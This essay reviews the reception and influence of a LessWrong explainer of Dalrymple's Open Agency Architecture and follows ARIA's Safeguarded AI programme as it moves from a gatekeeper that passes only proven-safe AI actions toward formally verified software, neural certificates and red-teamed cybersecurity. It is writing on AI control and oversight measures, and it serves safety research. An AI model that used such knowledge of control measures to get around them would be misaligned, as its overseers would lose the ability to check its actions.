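Nobody had publicly built the game when one of the explainer's writers reviewed it for LessWrong's 2023 Review. The reviewer gave the lack of prototypes as the main reason for not recommending such "safe by design" research to policymakers more often. If the game was simple, someone should have built it by then, and if it wasn't, people needed to know. A working version would also have shown newcomers how the plan was supposed to work. It could have tested whether a cautious planner still finds anything useful to do, though it could not have shown that the method scales to the real world.

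Someone who replied to the puzzled student guessed that "Super Mario" meant a video-game demonstration of Safeguarded AI, and later pointed to a new call for proposals. ARIA's *Opportunity seed funding call mathematics for safe AI* invited self-contained prototypes of a Safeguarded AI workflow in "incrementally more advanced environments (e.g. Atari games)". ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* page offered up to £500,000 per project. ARIA's list of funded projects includes Kosoy's research agenda and SafePlanBench, led by Agustín Martinez Suñé at Oxford.

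SafePlanBench may be the closest thing to the missing prototype. Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, part of a survey of safety research, lists a SafePlanBench paper by Martinez Suñé and Tan Zhi Xuan that evaluates a "guaranteed safe" approach for agents based on language models. No infra-Bayesian Super Mario seems to have appeared by December 2026. ARIA now has less reason to want one, because its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* moves away from the gatekeeper, the component that would let through only actions proved safe.

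### A robot factory

A more sceptical reviewer, also writing for the 2023 Review, thought Kolly and Segerie had explained the plan and its main difficulties reasonably well. But the reviewer had talked to Dalrymple in person and found him more specific than the post, with extra tricks and proposals. These made the plan easier to understand but did little to change the reviewer's mind.

The reviewer still doubted the world model, the model checking and the politics, and found it very implausible that building a good enough simulation would be as easy as building the Large Hadron Collider. Clearer writing would not have removed these doubts. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence of the wider approach, responds to similar complaints about world models, guarantees and safety specifications. It attributes some of them to misunderstanding and argues that none defeats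 the case for serious investment.

Two of the reviewer's remarks do point to gaps in the explanation. The reviewer endorsed an earlier commenter's objection and understood Dalrymple to require people to verify everything on the computer, but the reply about zero-days had suggested that clearing individual actions might be enough. The reviewer also took the plan to be a "stable end state" because it offered no safe way to automate safety research, although Dalrymple had called it a stop-gap in the draft's footnote. The reviewer had discussed the plan with Dalrymple and was still unsure what it had to verify and how long it was meant to last.

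The reviewer wanted concrete cases, such as how people would prove the safety of a superhumanly efficient factory that makes robots. The reviewer also asked whether AI could control household robots, write software for people's computers or design objects for manufacture, and, if some of these were out of scope, why that was acceptable. The factory was the main test, since an AI that could not run one safely would not be very useful. The test is demanding because a proof that no robot hits a worker on the factory floor would not cover what the robots do after they leave.

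Dalrymple did offer a case of this kind in a comment. Robots could install solar panels without harming animals or permanently altering existing structures, speaking to people only from a highly structured script. He thought people could probably specify this task without paralysing the system, but acknowledged that such tasks might not be enough to end the acute risk period.

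## What came of the explainer and of the plan?

The sceptical reviewer was taking part in the 2023 Review, in which LessWrong's members voted for the best posts of that year. Despite the reviewer's doubts, the explainer came 24th. *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, published in February 2025, lists it as number 23, counting from 0. Members had written 6,264 posts in 2023 and nominated 662 of them. Of those, 209 received at least one review and a positive vote total, and the top fifty went into a "Best of LessWrong" collection.

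Only 408 people voted, and the organisers gave more weight to voters with higher standing on the forum, multiplying each vote by about 8 or 9 for most long-term users and by as much as 14 for a few. The result therefore reflects what a fairly small group of committed members thought of the post nearly two years after it appeared. It doesn't show whether they valued the explanation or the plan. By then Dalrymple had government funding, which could have made any account of the plan seem more important.

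Forum points are another rough measure. In February 2026 the topic page *Open Agency Architecture* showed 167 points for the explainer and 80 for the draft. But Dalrymple's *A list of core AI safety problems*, a five-minute read, had 165, so readers did not simply prefer Kolly and Segerie's writing to his. That post does not appear in the Review's results, perhaps only because nobody reviewed it, while the explainer had two reviews, one by Segerie.

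People also kept linking to the explainer, though less and less often. LessWrong lists twenty later posts that link to it, not counting duplicates: eleven from 2023, five from 2024, three from 2025 and one from March 2026. The highest-scoring of these posts is a survey of alignment research. The links show that people found the explainer useful as a reference, but very few show whether it changed what anyone did.

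### Who acted on it?

The first sign of practical influence came three weeks after publication, when the AI Objectives Institute set out a roadmap for a small working version of the OAA. The institute wants AI to serve goals that the public has helped set. It encouraged readers to study both the draft and the explainer, and called the explainer the more technically detailed of the two.

The institute planned to begin with ordinary institutional decisions, such as how to divide a public budget. Suppose a city has £1 million and five proposals. Each way of dividing up to £1 million among them is a possible decision. At first the "world model" could be a council of experts who write down what they expect from each decision. Members of the public would say which features of a decision matter to them, and software would look for a fair compromise. This would have been an easy way to test the elicitors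 and the bargaining, but it would have shown little about whether proofs can restrain a very capable AI. Segerie later thought that people at the institute had tried something, but did not know of any public result.

Some of the roadmap's projects, including the one that trains a language model to write PRISM models, also appear in the explainer's annex. This is weak evidence that the explainer influenced the roadmap, because Dalrymple wrote much of the annex and had also written some bargaining code for the institute's project. The roadmap's list of obstacles is better evidence, because it includes the lack of infra-Bayesian computation, the difficulty of checking an unfamiliar framework and the limits of reinforcement learning, all of which Kolly and Segerie had raised in their own criticism.

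The clearest evidence of the explainer's influence is a reader's comment on Segerie's review. The reader said the explainer was one of their first introductions to the plan and convinced them that it was crazy but "maybe not impossible". It then led them to work on projects such as the "multi-author manifesto" that Segerie had mentioned. The manifesto is almost certainly *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper by Dalrymple, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and others, which describes a family of approaches to AI safety that includes Safeguarded AI. The explainer therefore seems to have brought in at least one contributor. It probably did not cause the paper, since Dalrymple had already called for a public position paper with famous signatories in his roadmap in the annex.

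In May 2024 another reader, whose strengths were in mathematical research, explained on LessWrong why they wanted to work on Dalrymple's programme. They had started with a weekend research sprint, then spent a couple of months reading and talking to people, including Segerie, and were now learning the relevant mathematics. They cited the explainer, but took most of their list of needed work from ARIA's documents. It is unclear how much of their interest came from the explainer rather than from the conversations or the prospect of funded work.

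The explainer also influenced Segerie's thinking. Segerie called the plan an inspiration for "constructability", the idea, argued in an April 2024 post, that people may soon be able to build general AI as plain code. Segerie suggested that Dalrymple's plan could "decay gracefully" into constructability by replacing formal verification with traditional software engineering. People could still read what they had built, but they would lose the guarantee that covers every case the world model allows.

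Dalrymple became a programme director at ARIA in 2023, not long after the explainer came out, but nothing suggests that the explainer helped him get the job. He was good at winning support in person. One commenter under the explainer had talked with him for more than twenty hours over two months and had decided to put time and resources into the plan, giving it a 10–20% chance of becoming a credible alternative to scaled-up language models within a couple of years. The commenter also said that Dalrymple often persuaded researchers to work on his ideas after a couple of hours' conversation. The explainer reached some people he had not met, but he secured the funding and built the coalition mostly himself.

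### The roadmap and what happened

Reviewing the explainer, Segerie was proud of it as a piece of teaching and praised how it builds up gradually and separates what is important from what is not. Segerie was also impressed that Dalrymple had done much better than expected at ARIA, with $74 million over four years. Segerie still considered the OAA the only plan that could produce an AI powerful enough to end the acute risk period, and thought it could do so fairly democratically, but added that "it's probably not going to happen in time".

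Segerie also compared the roadmap with what had happened and found that the plan's non-technical parts were on track but its technical parts were behind. The table extends that comparison to 2026.

| Stage | Planned date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Academic experiments | Third quarter of 2023 | ARIA hired many mathematicians to work on the modelling language. By Segerie's review, nobody had built the Super Mario game or trained the heuristics for model checking. Language models had more or less learned to write PRISM without a special project. |
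| 2. Projects inside AI companies | Fourth quarter of 2023 | Segerie thought ARIA's funding had made this stage unnecessary. |
| 3. A formal agreement among AI companies to invest more in the OAA | Late 2024 or 2025, and no later than 2028 | Dalrymple had public money and a position paper, but no such agreement is known. |
| 4. An international consortium | 2029 | ARIA's programme is due to end in 2027. |

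Segerie described the third stage as "almost here", which overstated the progress. The roadmap listed a position paper as only one of several things needed to win over the companies, along with introductions to their chief executives and a finished bargaining mechanism. Government funding can pay for research, but it doesn't commit any company to using the results. Segerie's other comments also suggest that the stage was further off. He said that international coordination had turned out to be an even bigger bottleneck than expected, and that a "CERN for AI" was still outside what politicians would seriously discuss.

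### From a gatekeeper to verified software

By March 2024 Dalrymple considered the draft "largely outdated" by his programme thesis for ARIA, according to a note he added at the top. He had stopped using the name "OAA", although he still regarded Safeguarded AI as an open agency architecture.

In that first thesis, Dalrymple set out to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. He hoped success would persuade others to deploy powerful AI only behind a gatekeeper. ARIA (2024) announced in August that Bengio had joined as scientific director. The programme had three parts: tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning, and applications in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. For the machine learning part, ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* offered a single £18 million grant, with applications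 due by 1 October 2025.

ARIA never awarded the grant. Dalrymple gave the reasons in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published that November. Every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he had expected, and he now thought many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop would soon arrive without it. He told colleagues he would probably choose none of the applicants. ARIA's technology chief asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and they did.

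Fast AI progress eased one of Kolly and Segerie's worries by producing AI capable enough to help with modelling and proofs. But it made another worse by leaving companies less time to agree on how to use such AI.

ARIA then changed the applications too, dropping a planned second round of industrial projects and turning to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the original applications were meant to demonstrate a much safer way to offer AI than a general-purpose chat service, but rapid progress had disproved "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper protects people only from AI that has to pass through it, so if attackers can use powerful models directly, defenders also need software that is harder to break into.

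Dalrymple became the programme's technical adviser in spring 2026 and handed its leadership to Nora Ammann, who had helped shape it from the start. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) notes that he had led the programme for almost three years and that directors typically serve for three, so the handover does not in itself imply a judgment on the plan.

Ammann confirmed the new direction in *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis that replaced Dalrymple's in May 2026. She moved the £18 million to the tools and judged that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme would instead try to make society more resilient, starting with secure software.

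This is a much smaller aim than helping to end the acute risk period. In November 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for demonstrating the new tools was a formally verified firewall that would protect connections to power grids and water systems. It would be useful, but it would not stop someone from building a dangerous AI elsewhere.

Much of the technical approach has survived, though. The explainer lists seven mathematical formalisms that Dalrymple wanted to unify, and Ammann still wants a common language in which people can combine many kinds of model. A proof about a whole power grid, for example, would have to combine continuous equations for voltages, on-or-off states for switches, and probabilities for demand. Ammann also wants the language to handle both ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty. She compared the most ambitious version to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, which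 became the foundation of SQL databases.

Other parts of the explainer's diagram have recognisable successors. Ammann's programme includes version control for models, AI that helps people state what they want and spot gaps in it, and bargaining methods for combining their preferences. One of her example safety conditions, which limits the probability of harm relative to doing nothing, also helps with the balance that the credal set has to strike. Suppose the set includes a far-fetched model in which disaster has a 90% chance whatever anyone does. An absolute limit of 1% would rule out every plan, but a limit of one percentage point above doing nothing would still allow a plan that leaves the risk at 90%.

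ARIA's recent funding has concentrated on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* describes a £20 million call for three to six teams to build critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists 31 October 2026 as the cut-off for the autumn round and says that a separate "red team" will attack each system. The attacks are a sensible addition because a proof can be correct and still rest on a wrong assumption about what an attacker can do. In November, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* still said that ARIA would announce the winners of an earlier cybersecurity call in the coming months.

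ARIA's *Funded projects* listed Kosoy's mathematical project as closed in September 2026, while several projects on modelling languages and proof certificates were still active.

### How far has verification come?

Kolly and Segerie's figures for verifying neural networks are given in neurons and stop at 2022. Size is only part of the difficulty, because a controller acts repeatedly in a changing environment and a proof has to cover the whole system over time. In May 2026 Ammann wrote that it may not be tractable to find a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable.

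She considered neural certificates a promising alternative. A certificate is a mathematical object whose existence guarantees the property people want, and which is much easier to check than to find. Suppose a neural network controls a machine's temperature, and a deviation of more than 1 degree from the target is dangerous. Nobody can check every possible future. But suppose a checker can prove that, from any deviation of up to 1 degree, the next one is at most 80% as large plus 0.1 degrees for outside disturbances. The largest possible next deviation is then

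0.8 × 1 + 0.1 = 0.9 degrees

which is still within the safe range. The same argument applies to every later step, so a machine that starts in the safe range never leaves it.

The quantity to track is obvious in this example, but in a complicated system it often has to be found, so researchers train a second neural network to find a suitable one. The checker must still confirm the one-step condition for every state in the range, and methods such as branch and bound can help it do so. As in Dalrymple's draft, nobody has to trust the AI that does the searching.

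Researchers had published work on trained certificates by 2021. An April 2026 paper by Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, which is on Ammann's reading list, addresses a more recent question: how to combine certificates for separate parts into one for the whole system. The OAA would need something like this on an enormous scale, because its world model is made of many smaller ones. A certificate for one controller establishes much less than a proof about a policy that acts across the whole economy.

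The cybersecurity projects avoid much of this difficulty because they prove things about ordinary software. This has worked before in HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, where verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter that could carry a crew. The obstacle was the human effort required, which grew quickly with the size of the system. Ammann is betting that AI can now do that work. The need for verification is also growing, because AI writes code much faster than people can check it. She cited a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks.

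Ammann still saw a risk in depending on AI for so much of the work. Even with a sound checker, the amount of useful help people get depends on how reliable and well aligned the AI is. One open question she listed was whether leading models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030".

### Reading the explainer today

The draft now has a warning at the top, but the explainer does not. The most prominent update is Segerie's review, which predates ARIA's change of course. In February 2026, the forum's topic page still recommended Dalrymple's first ARIA thesis as the most up-to-date account, three months after he had explained why the programme was changing.

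The explainer is still a good introduction to the reasoning behind the OAA. It explains why people might want a readable world model, limits on harm and worst-case guarantees, and those explanations do not depend on ARIA's plans. Its criticisms also still hold up, especially the worry that AI companies would not agree to use such a costly method. But a newcomer who took it as a description of Safeguarded AI would expect a simulation of the world and a powerful policy trained inside it, whereas the programme is mostly building verification tools and secure software.

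Ammann's thesis is the better guide to that programme, and its opening overview is easy to follow. It covers the acute risk period, the reason for the original plan, in much less detail. A reader who wants to understand both the plan and the programme could start with the explainer's overview, skip the roadmap, and then read Ammann's section on theory, where Dalrymple's common modelling language reappears.
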